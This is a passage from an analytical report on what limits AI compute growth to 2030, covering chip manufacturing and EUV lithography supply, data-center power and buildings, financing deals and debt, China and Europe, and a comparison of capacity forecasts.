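In 2023, the main limit was packaging, a late step in chip manufacturing. TSMC had too little capacity for CoWoS, the process it uses to mount an AI processor and its memory close together on a shared base. The shortage eased fairly quickly because packaging is much simpler than making the chips. Manufacturers could also shift some production from phones and PCs to AI chips. Data-center builders had no comparable capacity to redirect, and power and buildings became the main limit in 2024 and 2025.

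The best-known evidence that buildings can limit deployment comes from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, who spoke on the BG2 podcast at the end of October 2025. Techzine's *Satya Nadella* reports that the host asked him about a claim by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, that there would be no surplus of compute for two to three years. Tom's Hardware quotes Nadella as replying that Microsoft's problem was "not a supply issue of chips". He said the company had chips in storage because it lacked "warm shells", meaning buildings with power and cooling ready for servers.

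Nadella didn't say how many chips were waiting, so we can't tell whether the number was higher than the usual delay between delivery and installation would explain. According to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's 19 November earnings call, Nvidia said that cloud companies were sold out, all installed GPUs were in use, and power, financing, memory and chip manufacturing were all constraints. Both accounts can be true, because chips waiting in a warehouse don't count as installed.

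By March 2026, buildings and chips were both in short supply. Patel reported that Oracle and CoreWeave had already sold nearly all the new capacity opening that quarter, and that late data centers had kept several cloud companies from delivering everything they had promised. Google, by contrast, couldn't get enough TPUs made to fill its data centers, so it had to install many Nvidia GPUs.

The shortage soon affected users. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. Anthropic's shortage in 2026 came partly from its own caution. AI labs often have to buy capacity before they know how much demand they will have, and Anthropic had deliberately signed for less than it might need.

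### The case for chips: three and a half machines per gigawatt

Patel argues that chip manufacturing will be the longer-lasting limit, and that by 2028 or 2029 the supply of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines will limit chip production. These machines use light to print the finest patterns on silicon wafers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and each costs $300 million to $400 million.

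In March 2026, Patel calculated how many of these machines are needed to make enough chips each year for one gigawatt of IT power. The calculation is based on Nvidia's Rubin generation and counts passes, where one pass prints one layer on one wafer.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Wafers for the main processors (3-nanometer process) | 55,000 |
| EUV passes per wafer | 20 |
| Passes for the main processors | 1.1 million |
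| Passes including 6,000 wafers of other chips and 170,000 of memory | About 2 million |
| Passes per machine per year, at 75 an hour and 90% uptime | 591,000 |
| Machines per gigawatt per year | 3.4, which Patel rounds to 3.5 |

Chipmakers already have 250 to 300 of ASML's EUV lithography machines. ASML can make about 70 more in 2026 and 80 in 2027, and Patel expects it to make a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade. That would bring the total to about 700 in 2030, enough to make 200 GW of AI chips a year if the machines made nothing else.

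The 200 GW figure is a ceiling, and probably a little high for 2030. ASML ships each machine in parts, and reassembling and testing it takes many months, so machines delivered in 2030 would add little that year. Excluding them leaves about 600 machines, which could supply 170 GW. Some machines are also needed to make chips for phones, PCs and ordinary processors. But Patel doesn't account for new machines getting faster, which would raise the ceiling.

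The ceiling is also far above current use. If the 30 GW that Patel expects the world to add in 2026 all used chips like Rubin, making those chips would occupy about 105 lithography machines, or 35 to 42% of those installed. The machines therefore don't limit AI compute yet. Memory and TSMC's capacity for 3-nanometer wafers are the tighter limits within chip manufacturing.

The argument for a later limit depends on ASML being slow to expand. Each machine contains about 18 extremely precise mirrors, made mainly by the German company Carl Zeiss with a small, highly specialized workforce. The supply chain includes more than 10,000 companies. Many suppliers remember earlier booms that ended badly, so they tend to plan for less than their customers want. By August, Carl Zeiss had accepted that it would need to supply enough mirrors for 100 machines a year, but Patel still expected only about 100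 machines in 2030.

Expanding faster could make a great deal of money. The 3.5 machines behind each gigawatt cost about $1.2 billion, while the data center costs about $50 billion by Patel's estimate. His interviewer therefore doubted that the shortage could last. Patel agreed that investment would eventually raise production, but expected the signal to take years to reach the smallest suppliers.

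Older factories can make AI chips without EUV machines, but they are a poor substitute because each chip does less computation. A model has to be spread over more chips, and moving data between them takes time. Patel says that for some models at high speed, Nvidia's Blackwell chips outperform its older Hopper chips by about 20 times, although the two are made with similar processes. A new chip designed for an older process could use some of the same improvements, but not all of them. Memory is a more promising place to reduce the need for EUV machines, because stacking memory cells vertically would take fewer EUV passes for the same amount of storage. Manufacturers plan to introduce this around the end of the decade.

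Power, by contrast, can come from many sources. Patel's firm tracks 16 manufacturers of gas-powered generating equipment, with data-center orders for hundreds of gigawatts. Patel also argues that roughly 20% of the American grid's capacity of about 1,000 GW sits idle except during a few peak hours. Batteries and small power plants could cover those hours and free up to 200 GW for data centers, although he concedes that regulations make this difficult.

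Labor is a harder problem for his argument. Patel calls it a "humongous constraint" and expects electricians' wages to double or triple. His interviewer estimated from the workforce at Abilene that building 100 GW at once would take about 400,000 people, compared with roughly 800,000 electricians in the United States. Patel's answer is to move the work to factories in Asia, which could ship complete blocks of power and cooling equipment, or whole rows of servers.

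### The case for powered sites

Patel says a data center takes less than a year to build, compared with two to three years for a chip factory. His estimate leaves out the wait for transformers, which brings the total to 29 to 44 months, about as long as a chip factory takes. A new grid connection can take even longer.

Patel's substitutes for grid power also depend on some of the same scarce inputs. A site with ship engines or fuel cells still needs transformers, electricians, an air permit and usually a gas pipeline, as the New Mexico campus showed. The IEA found that only about a fifth of American projects with onsite gas plants had started work on the site. Patel expects about half of the capacity added near the end of the decade to use onsite power. For that to happen, many more projects would have to start work.

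Even Nvidia has started to reserve buildings. In its results for the quarter that ended in July 2026, Nvidia said it had "secured land, power and shell capacity" for its computing equipment at a campus in Ohio, through a partnership with the developer SB Energy. Nvidia would have less reason to do this if its customers could easily find places for its chips. It may also want to keep competitors out, since many data centers could hold either its GPUs or another company's chips.

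Buyers can deal with scarce sites by getting capacity from developers who already have the power connections, permits and equipment that a new site would have to wait for. Anthropic and the cloud company Fluidstack are doing this at five sites, with several developers at once, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026).

Nvidia's sales suggest how much data-center capacity its chips need. Its data-center revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. If servers and network cost $26 billion to $42 billion per gigawatt, that would buy the equipment for roughly 2.6 to 4.1 GW of IT power. The actual figure is probably higher, because Nvidia's revenue doesn't include every part of a server. For comparison, SynMax's forecast for the United States implies that 4 to 5 GW of data centers of all kinds would open per quarter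 in the second half of the year.

Nvidia's chips alone could therefore fill much of the new American capacity, although many of them go to other countries. Google's and Amazon's chips also need space, so a large surplus of empty data-center space is unlikely. CBRE found that only 1.4% of the capacity in the main American markets was vacant. But if buildings had fallen far behind chips, buyers would have had little reason to take twice as much equipment as a year earlier.

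### Why both arguments can hold

Buildings and chips can both be scarce because the shortage depends on the company and the date:

| Company or place | Date | Scarcest input | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | October 2025 | Powered halls | Chips in storage |
| OpenAI | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Money | Suppliers refused to sign contracts |
| Google | Early 2026 | Its own chips | Too few TPUs to fill its halls |
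| Meta, Prometheus | 2026 | Power | Tents finished before their power plants |
| Horinger, China | 2026 | Chips | About a quarter of rack places empty |

Companies could in principle fix some of these mismatches by trading chips or data-center space. Microsoft had spare GPUs while Google had halls to fill, but competitors rarely lend each other chips, and a hall designed for one type of rack may not suit another. Cloud contracts move some capacity between companies. SpaceX, for example, is expected to rent much of its new capacity to AI labs that can earn more from it.

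Chip suppliers and data-center builders also adjust to each other. Patel says that Nvidia watches data-center construction when deciding how many chips to order, and builders can see how many chips they are likely to get. A shortage of buildings in one year can therefore reduce chip orders for a later year. Over time, this keeps chips and buildings close to balance, so a fairly small delay in either can make it the limit.

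In the United States, powered halls are at least as likely as chips to be the limit in 2026 and 2027, because any site that can open by then already exists and any equipment that will arrive in time has already been ordered. Patel's argument is stronger for the years around 2030. By then, builders will have had time to install onsite power and manufacturers will have had time to expand electrical-equipment factories, while ASML's output will have grown by less than half. But this assumes that the workforce and transformer factories expand, which requires factory owners to believe that the boom will last.

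### Money and the contracts behind it

An owner has to pay for land, electrical equipment and construction before the first chip arrives. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing*, Huang put the cost of a one-gigawatt data center at $50 to 60 billion, including $15 to 17 billion for land, power and the building. Hyperscalers have paid for much of this from their own earnings. Most other developers have to borrow, and lenders usually want a customer to commit to a long-term lease first.

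According to Patel, suppliers refused to sign new deals with OpenAI for about four months because they didn't think it had the money. Shares in Oracle and CoreWeave, which were building for OpenAI, fell for the same reason. After OpenAI announced that it had raised $110 billion, suppliers were willing to sign again.

Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue when it announced a $50 billion building program in November 2025. By August 2026, Epoch AI had identified nearly $50 billion of debt for it. Investors committed $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of Google TPU systems. AI XPV Platform, a company created for the purpose, borrows the money, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lenders pay out the loans in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the amount at risk never much exceeds the value of the equipment they could seize.

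Broadcom, which helps Google make TPUs, agreed to cover up to $29 billion of losses on $30 billion of this debt. The largest part of the supported debt pays 5.75% interest. The remaining $4.5 billion has no support from Broadcom and pays 8.5%. Only part of the 2.75-percentage-point difference reflects the value of Broadcom's promise, because the lenders with support are also repaid first.

A further $15.2 billion pays for the buildings, and lenders provided it before construction began. The last column shows Epoch's debt figures divided by IT power.

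| Project | IT power | Debt | Debt per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | 378 MW | $3.20 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | 207 MW | $1.73 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | 168 MW | $1.30 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | 430 MW | $5.70 billion | $13.3 million |
| Total | 1,428 MW | $15.18 billion | $10.6 million |

On average, the debt covers almost 90% of Epoch's $12 million facility cost. At River Bend and Meridian Arc, the debt exceeds that cost, probably because these facilities are more expensive than Epoch's typical one or because the loans also cover interest and fees.

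Construction delays put these lenders at risk because Fluidstack starts paying rent only when it receives a building. At Lake Mariner, the developer TeraWulf has promised to fund the completion of the buildings, and Google will cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Google's promise takes effect only when the lease on a building begins, so it doesn't protect lenders against a late opening. The debt carries 7.75% interest, or about $248 million a year. If the whole site opened six months late, the borrower would owe about $124 million in interest for those months with no rent to cover it.

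Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. The case supports this for a fast-growing lab with rich suppliers behind it. But Google or Broadcom backed all but $4.5 billion, or about 9%, of the nearly $50 billion. Broadcom and its partners want to extend the arrangement to more than 20 GW by 2028. If every gigawatt needed a guarantee as large as the first, Broadcom's guarantees would total up to $580 billion. Later deals may need less support if Anthropic keeps paying, and others could provide some of that support. Nvidia has announced plans with six investment firms to raise over $500 billion for AI infrastructure, although they had not yet signed final agreements.

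Hyperscalers are also beginning to need outside money. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that capital expenditure at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Oracle grew about 70% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, while cash flow from their operations grew about 23% a year. If these trends continued, capital expenditure would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

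The date when spending exceeds cash flow varies by company. Oracle had already passed it and Amazon was reaching it, while Alphabet would follow in early 2027, Meta in the third quarter of 2027 and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2028. The date for the five companies combined moves by a few months depending on which quarters Epoch includes and how it treats seasonal changes. In August, Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported that spending had begun to exceed cash flow in the second quarter.

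Companies can keep building after passing this point. All five remain profitable, partly because accountants spread the cost of equipment over several years. They can borrow, sell shares or lease data centers instead, and FactSet (2026) found that they were increasingly doing all three. Analysts' forecasts of their 2026 spending on AI rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). A shortage of money would normally lower such forecasts, though some of the increase may reflect higher prices for memory and other equipment.

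Heavier borrowing makes construction more dependent on financial markets. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026 warned that the financing of AI had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread. It also said that uncertainty about the pace of data-center development had contributed to swings in asset prices.

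The Bank of England expected hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank put their total debts and other commitments at more than $4 trillion. Many of those commitments, such as leases and guarantees, don't appear as debt in company accounts, so lenders can't easily tell how much a company already owes.

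Higher interest rates alone would probably not stop much construction. In Epoch's cost model, raising the cost of capital from 9% to 11% increases the yearly cost of a gigawatt by about 6%, from $8.7 billion to $9.2 billion. That is still below the $10 billion to $15 billion the compute rents for. Construction would slow much more if lenders refused new loans, or if they expected rents to fall before the buildings opened.

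Some people in the industry think capital is already the main limit, and an article by The Information introducing a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda makes this case. It cites a McKinsey projection of 156 GW of data-center demand by 2030, which would require almost $7 trillion. All three companies rent out compute and depend heavily on outside funding, so money is likely to limit them sooner than it limits Microsoft. Alderson disagrees and attributes most delays to shortages of power, chips, memory and construction workers.

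Patel also said in August that "the world is capital constrained". He expected capital expenditure of about $2 trillion in 2027, while the AI labs would earn only hundreds of billions. In his view, this is one reason nobody will soon pay for a rapid expansion at companies like Carl Zeiss. A shortage of money could prolong the chip shortage, even though data centers with a reliable customer can still get loans.

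### China and Europe

Good chips are the scarcest input in China, which can leave a data center with less computing capacity per megawatt. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100e in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 476 H100e per megawatt, compared with nearly 1,200 at Colossus 2. Epoch AI reported on 6 November that Horinger had 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. It had about 18% of the power that Colossus 2 had before its late-November expansion, so size explains only part of the gap.

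Some space also appears to be unfilled. Reported rack occupancy in the wider Horinger development area is about 76%, a rate Epoch AI applies to Huawei's buildings. Some of the space may be empty because new halls take time to fill. Buildings at the site have taken about two years from the start of the shell to nearly full operation, longer than at Abilene, where most of the work took 12 to 18 months. More chips would not immediately give China as much compute as the United States.

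DeepSeek's plans depend more clearly on chip supply. According to TechNode (2026), the company is building a gigawatt-scale data center in Inner Mongolia and plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips there, but the schedule depends on how many Huawei can make.

Huawei's main problem is memory. SemiAnalysis forecast that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC would have enough capacity for Huawei's processors by the end of 2025. But Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Nvidia also gets almost 3 times as much computing from each gigabyte, which Epoch expects to rise to 9 times by 2028. Together, these estimates put Nvidia's total computing output at about 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times in 2028.

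Chip imports could quickly shift China's limit from chips to finished data-center halls. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million Nvidia H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. If an H200 server needs as much power as an H100 server, those chips would need about 4.4 GW of IT power, more than 25 times Horinger's current capacity.

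European companies can buy Nvidia's best chips, but Europe has only about 5% of the world's AI compute. This is partly because developers can wait up to ten years for a grid connection, and partly because most of the largest AI companies are American. Patel estimates that more than 70% of AI data centers are in the United States.

A grid shortage in Europe reduces the world's compute less than it reduces Europe's. A company that can't get power in Frankfurt can install the same chips in Texas or rent capacity there, unless its customers or the law require the data to stay in Europe. But a company can't avoid a worldwide chip shortage by moving. Power limits world compute only when the other places where companies could build are also short of power.

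## What forecasts to 2030 assume about construction

Forecasts of the world's AI data-center capacity in 2030 range from about 100 GW to well over 300 GW. Part of the spread comes from different expectations about demand, but much of it comes from what forecasters count. Those who count chips usually assume that a building will be ready for every chip, while those who count buildings get much lower totals.

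### Four ways to make a forecast

One way to forecast capacity is to list known projects, discount the doubtful ones and add up the rest. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) uses this method and forecasts 118 GW for American data centers of all kinds in 2030. Seven months earlier, the firm's forecast was about 78 GW. It rose mainly because developers had announced another 101 GW of projects.

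A site count treats construction as a limit, but it can't include projects that nobody has announced. Even with the wait for transformers, a developer could start in 2027 or 2028 and still open in 2030, so a list made in 2026 will miss some of the capacity available in 2030 and is of little use for more distant years. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) cites a November 2026 IEA report that counted 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of around 50 GW. Patel expects the world to add at least that much in 2027 alone.

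Another method starts with an estimate of how many AI chips factories can make each year. The forecaster converts the chips to H100e and multiplies by the power each one needs. The gigawatts are calculated from the chip supply, so the method doesn't test whether the data centers can be built. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, used this method for AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress published by the AI Futures Project.

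Consultancies often start their forecasts from demand and the spending needed to meet it. McKinsey's *Data center demands* puts demand for AI capacity at 44 GW in 2025 and 156 GW in 2030. Bain's *How Can We Meet AI's Insatiable Demand for Compute Power* (2025) says global compute requirements could reach 200 GW by 2030, half of it in the United States. These figures describe what customers would use, which may be more than builders can supply. Bain worried mainly about money, estimating that the industry would need $2 trillion in yearly revenue to pay for the computing and would fall $800 billion short.

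Some forecasts extend a past trend, as Pilz and colleagues did for the largest AI supercomputer and Epoch AI did for the largest training run. These forecasts account for construction limits only to the extent that construction slowed growth in the past.

The IEA combines several methods and expects less growth because of bottlenecks. It projects in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centers of all kinds will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about twice as much as in 2025. Consumption at AI-focused sites triples over the same period, growing 25% a year, compared with 50% in 2025. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, lists the bottlenecks behind this outlook: gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and transmission lines for power, and memory and advanced packaging for chips.

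### The AI 2027 forecast and the stock now

In April 2025, Dean estimated that the world had 10 million H100 equivalents and predicted 100 million by the end of 2027. The forecast multiplies two yearly growth factors, 1.35 for chip efficiency and 1.65 for chip production. Production depends on packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Dean expected output of both to double each year, but used a lower factor for chip production because newer chips are harder to make. He expected wafers to become the limit only after 2027, when yearly growth in chip production would slow to a factor of about 1.25.

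The next table compares the forecast with later estimates. The compute estimate for 2026 is based on Epoch's database, where the five sites with the most compute average about 1,100 H100e per megawatt. At that ratio, the database's 15.7 GW of IT power would support about 17 million H100e. Epoch estimates that the database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, so the world total would be about 38 million.

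| End of year | Dean's forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, compute | 18 million H100e | About 20 million sold, 16 million running |
| 2025, power | 15 GW | About 30 GW |
| 2026, compute | 40 million H100e | About 38 million (22–58 million) |
| 2026, power | 29 GW | About 44 GW (26–68 GW) |

Dean's compute forecast has held up well so far, although the range for 2026 is wide. The 38 million figure may be slightly high, because smaller and older sites tend to have less compute per megawatt. The forecast was also close on the leading company's share. It predicted 9% of 18 million H100e around the end of 2025, or 1.6 million, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million.

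The power forecast was much too low. Dean assumed that an H100 needs 1,000 watts at a data center's peak, but in Epoch's figures it needs 1,453 watts of IT power, or 1,700 to 2,000 watts with cooling and conversion losses. The industry therefore had to build far more capacity than the forecast implied, and did so. Dean also expected AI data-center spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027, but Patel puts it slightly above that in 2026.

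Reaching 100 million H100e on time would require adding 62 million in 2027. If chips deliver 35% more computing per watt than GB200 servers, this would take about 50 GW of new facility power in one year. Total AI capacity would then be about 94 GW, rather than the 62 GW Dean calculated. The forecast could still come true, but it now depends on building at this rate, and it includes no analysis of whether that is feasible.

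### Later forecasts based on chips

The AI Futures Project has since lowered its expectations for 2030. Its 2025 forecast implied 435 GW of AI compute by then, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI. An earlier draft of *Compute Forecast* gives the project's newer figure as 300 GW, to be published in a scenario called AI 2030. The project said in spring 2026 that it was still writing its next big scenario, and it did not seem to have published the new forecast by early December. The 300 GW figure is therefore second-hand, and the construction assumptions behind it are unknown.

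Europe 2031 extends the 2030 forecast of 300 GW by one year, using a logistic curve, which rises quickly and then levels off, and projects 373 GW for 2031. The world had about 30 GW at the start of 2026. Europe 2031 projects that yearly growth will slow from a factor of 2.2 to 1.25, mainly because of the shortage of lithography machines.

According to the forecast, if Europe built many more data centers, the world's total AI compute would probably stay the same, because factories already make chips at close to their maximum rate. This assumes that there are plenty of finished buildings elsewhere to house the chips. According to a footnote, faster power connections in Europe could bring some capacity online sooner, but the footnote does not specify the size or direction of the effect.

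To forecast Europe's own capacity, the project instead adds up the sites in its database of AI data centers of at least 10 MW. The total grows from about 2 GW at the end of 2026 to almost 21 GW in 2031, assuming that developers complete most of what they have announced. Zou and Taylor estimate that only about half of announced capacity in the United States gets built, so 21 GW is probably optimistic.

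Patel predicted in August 2026 that the world would add 30 GW of AI capacity in 2026, 50 GW in 2027, roughly 70 GW in 2028 and 90 to 100 GW in 2029. When the interviewer mentioned 80 GW for 2028, Patel called it the upper bound. Chip production determines much of the growth rate in this forecast, but Patel also expects high interest rates, local bans and other regulation to keep construction below what customers would pay for.

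There are two reasons to be cautious about these forecasts. Patel says 70% of new AI power capacity goes to the United States, which would be 21 GW in 2026, but SynMax expects only 14 to 16 GW of American data centers of all kinds. Patel also thinks China could add 50 GW in 2029. Unless the 90 to 100 GW forecast leaves out much of China's growth, China's share of the world's additions would rise from less than 10% in 2026 to at least half.

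### The forecasts side by side

Several other forecasts cover all data centers. Gartner (2026) expects their power demand to rise from 132 GW in 2026 to 290 GW in 2030 and says power availability already constrains AI. Morgan Stanley expects 316 GW of IT capacity in 2030, up from 136 GW at the end of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Forecasts 316 GW of Worldwide Data Center IT Capacity* (2026). The bank also expects American developers to be 32 GW short of power by 2028, which could leave cloud companies with chips they can't use. JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* (2026) forecasts less growth, with nearly 100 GW added from 2026 to 2030, enough to double the world's capacity.

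Bain's 2025 study gives 200 GW as the total requirement, but a Bain press release (2025) calls the same 200 GW "incremental", meaning on top of existing capacity. Another Bain forecast, described in T&D World's *Forecasts Predict More Disciplined Growth Ahead for Data Centers*, is for 163 GW across all data centers. It assumes moderate delays and a gradual improvement in the supply of power and components. Bain's *AI Data Center Forecast* (2026) also describes growth as "power-constrained".

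Pilz and colleagues calculated that the leading AI supercomputer would need 9 GW in June 2030 if past growth continued. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*, written with the research organization EPRI, gives 4 to 16 GW for the largest individual training runs that year.

| Forecast | Made | What it covers | Prediction | Role of construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean | April 2025 | AI, world | 100 million H100e and 62 GW, end of 2027 | Assumed to keep up |
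| AI Futures Project, in Europe 2031 | 2025 | AI, world | 435 GW by 2030 | Assumed to keep up |
| AI Futures Project, in Europe 2031's draft | 2026 | AI, world | 300 GW by 2030 | Unknown |
| Europe 2031 | 2026 | AI, world | 373 GW by 2031 | Assumed to keep up |
| Patel | August 2026 | AI, world | Adds 30, 50, 70 and 90–100 GW in 2026–2029 | Slows growth through finance and politics |
| McKinsey | April 2025 | AI, world | 156 GW in 2030 | Demand only |
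| McKinsey | April 2025 | All, world | 219 GW in 2030 | Demand only |
| Bain | September 2025 | Compute requirements, world | 200 GW by 2030 | Demand only |
| Bain, in T&D World | Undated | All, world | 163 GW by 2030 | Moderate delays |
| JLL | 2026 | All, world | Adds nearly 100 GW in 2026–2030 | Grid named as a constraint |
| IEA | April 2026 | All, world | 950 TWh in 2030 | Explicit limit |
| Gartner | June 2026 | All, world | 290 GW in 2030 | Power named as a constraint |
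| BloombergNEF | July 2026 | All, United States | 118 GW in 2030 | Limits growth through the project pipeline |
| Morgan Stanley, in EconoTimes | By November 2026 | All, world | 316 GW of IT power in 2030 | Power gap estimated separately |
| Pilz and colleagues | April 2025 | One supercomputer | 9 GW in June 2030 | Past trend continues |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | One training run | 4–16 GW in 2030 | Past trend continues |

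The IEA's projection of 950 terawatt-hours in 2030 is equivalent to an average draw of 108 GW. Gartner's figures for 2026 imply that average draw is about half of power demand, and at that ratio the IEA's projection corresponds to roughly 220 GW of power demand. Including this estimate, the forecasts for all data centers in 2030 range from 163 GW to 316 GW.

McKinsey expects work other than AI to need 64 GW in 2030. Subtracting that from each total leaves about 100 to 250 GW for AI. The additions Patel expects would raise AI capacity from 30 GW at the start of 2026 to about 275 GW by the end of 2029. McKinsey did not expect the industry to add 31 GW a year until 2030, while Patel expects close to that amount in 2026.

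The forecasts disagree most about the United States. The AI Futures Project places 84% of its 300 GW there, or about 250 GW, and Europe 2031's share of just under 70% would give about 210 GW. BloombergNEF predicts 118 GW for all American data centers combined. Chip-based forecasts therefore require perhaps twice as much American data-center capacity as a forecaster can find by looking at projects.

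The two methods' forecasts have moved closer together, as BloombergNEF raised its figure by 52% and the AI Futures Project cut its own by 31%. Site counts tend to miss new projects, as SynMax's test showed, so BloombergNEF's forecast is more likely to be too low than too high. But closing the whole gap would take more than 90 GW of additional American capacity, and developers have yet to arrange the grid connections or onsite power that much of it would need.

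### Patel's gigawatts and Patel's dollars

Patel gave yearly spending as well as yearly additions, so the two can be checked against each other. The IT equipment goes in when a data center opens, while Patel says the buildings have to go up a year earlier:

Spending in year t = additions in t × IT cost per GW + additions in t + 1 × facility cost per GW

For 2026, Epoch's costs give 30 × $26 billion + 50 × $12 billion, or $1.38 trillion. The next table repeats the calculation for later years and for Patel's IT cost of $40 billion to $50 billion.

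| Year | With Epoch's IT cost | With Patel's IT cost | Spending according to Patel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $1.4 trillion | $1.8–2.1 trillion | A little over $1 trillion |
| 2027 | $2.1 trillion | $2.8–3.3 trillion | About $2 trillion |
| 2028 | $2.9–3.0 trillion | $3.9–4.7 trillion | $3–4 trillion |

Epoch's costs fit the later years well but overshoot 2026 by about $0.3 trillion. They also fit Patel's total of about $11 trillion for 2024 to 2029. If builders add another 100 GW in 2030, the formula gives $10.0 to 10.3 trillion for 2026 to 2029, which leaves $0.7 to 1.0 trillion for 2024 and 2025. Five technology companies spent more than $400 billion in 2025. The formula gives $13 to 16 trillion for the same four years if it uses Patel's IT cost instead.

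Payment dates could explain part of the gap in 2026. If builders pay half the cost of a facility in the year it opens, the total falls to $1.26 trillion, and if they pay all of it that year, the total falls to $1.14 trillion. The timing of chip purchases raises the 2026 total, because companies buy some chips a quarter before they use them, so part of that year's spending is for equipment that starts running in 2027, when additions are larger.

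Patel's total may also leave out spending by developers who lease their data halls to cloud companies. If it covers mainly technology companies, it would miss much of the $600 billion for facilities.

The gap nearly disappears if the 30 GW is facility power. Dividing all the capacities by 1.3 to convert them to IT power reduces the 2026 total from $1.38 trillion to $1.06 trillion. The later years then require more expensive servers, which is plausible. The server prices below are per gigawatt of IT power, calculated by subtracting Epoch's facility costs from total spending. For 2028, Patel gave IT spending directly (more than $2.5 trillion), so no subtraction was needed.

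| Year | Implied IT cost if Patel means IT power | If Patel means facility power |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $15 billion per GW | $26 billion per GW |
| 2027 | $23 billion per GW | $35 billion per GW |
| 2028 | $36 billion per GW | $46 billion per GW |

The last column starts at Epoch's cost for GB200 servers, is later within the range that Foxconn's Rubin figures imply, and ends within Patel's range of $40 to 50 billion. In the middle column, servers would cost $15 billion per gigawatt in 2026, far below any published estimate.

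Facility power is therefore the more natural reading of the forecast, but part of the interview is evidence against it. The interviewer estimated that adding 100 GW a year would cost $5 trillion at current prices, and Patel accepted this. That is $50 billion per gigawatt, which is a price for IT power. Patel then said that buildings and power plants for later years would raise the total to $7 to 10 trillion. Adding facilities for 150 GW at Epoch's cost and power plants for 200 GW at $1,500 to $3,500 per kilowatt would bring the total to $7.1 to 7.5 trillion, at the low end of that range.

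The figures for added capacity could also be wrong. If SynMax is right about the United States and 70% of new capacity is there, the world would add only 20 to 23 GW in 2026.

### What slower construction would change

One way to estimate how much construction matters is to treat Patel's additions as facility power, with 95 GW added in 2029 and an assumed 100 GW in 2030. The calculation starts from 30 GW and 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. (Patel agreed that the world would have more than 200 GW at the end of 2028, which would require a starting point above 50 GW.) The calculation also assumes that new chips provide 1,200 H100e per megawatt of IT power in 2026 and that this ratio improves by 35% a year.

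If everything opens on schedule, the world has 375 GW at the end of 2030. The other rows slow construction from 2027 onward.

| Construction from 2027 | Additions, 2027–2030 | Capacity, end of 2030 | Compute, end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On schedule | 50, 70, 95, 100 GW | 375 GW | 750 million H100e |
| Half of each year's capacity opens a year late | 25, 60, 82.5, 97.5 GW | 325 GW (−13%) | 670 million (−11%) |
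| All capacity opens a year late | 0, 50, 70, 95 GW | 275 GW (−27%) | 580 million (−22%) |
| At most 50 GW a year | 50, 50, 50, 50 GW | 260 GW (−31%) | 460 million (−39%) |
| At most 30 GW a year | 30, 30, 30, 30 GW | 180 GW (−52%) | 300 million (−61%) |

As at a single campus, a one-year delay reduces compute by a smaller percentage than power if the owners can wait and buy newer chips. Compute in 2030 then falls by 22%. If they have already bought their chips, and the halls open with the equipment planned for the year before, it falls by 41%.

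A cap reduces compute proportionally more than power, because it removes capacity mainly from the last years, when each megawatt would hold the most efficient chips. A cap of 50 GW puts the world about a year behind schedule at the end of 2030 and further behind after that, while a one-year delay leaves it one year behind however long growth continues.

The third row is an extreme case, since nobody expects all construction to stop for a year. The second row is closer to the delays in SynMax's test, but unlisted projects largely made up for those delays. A forecaster who has already allowed for ordinary delays would count them twice by subtracting them again. A cap is a better model of a shortage that more orders can't relieve quickly, such as a lack of electricians or transformers. The 30 GW cap is close to McKinsey's highest yearly addition, and it would leave the world with less than half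 the capacity of the scheduled path.

Most chip-based forecasts would give the same number of chips in every row, even if many of them were in storage.

### When one training run can start

Forecasters often try to predict when a company could train a model of a given size. The world's total data-center capacity is a poor guide to that date, because a training run needs many chips working together, usually at one site or a few connected ones.

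In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* treated power as a limit on training. It estimated that by 2030 a single campus of 1 to 5 GW could support a training run of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ operations, compared with about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. A network of American data centers with 2 to 45 GW could support 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰, if the connections between them were fast enough. A company willing to pay for new power stations could exceed these limits by planning three to five years ahead.

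The time a run takes at a given site follows from its compute:

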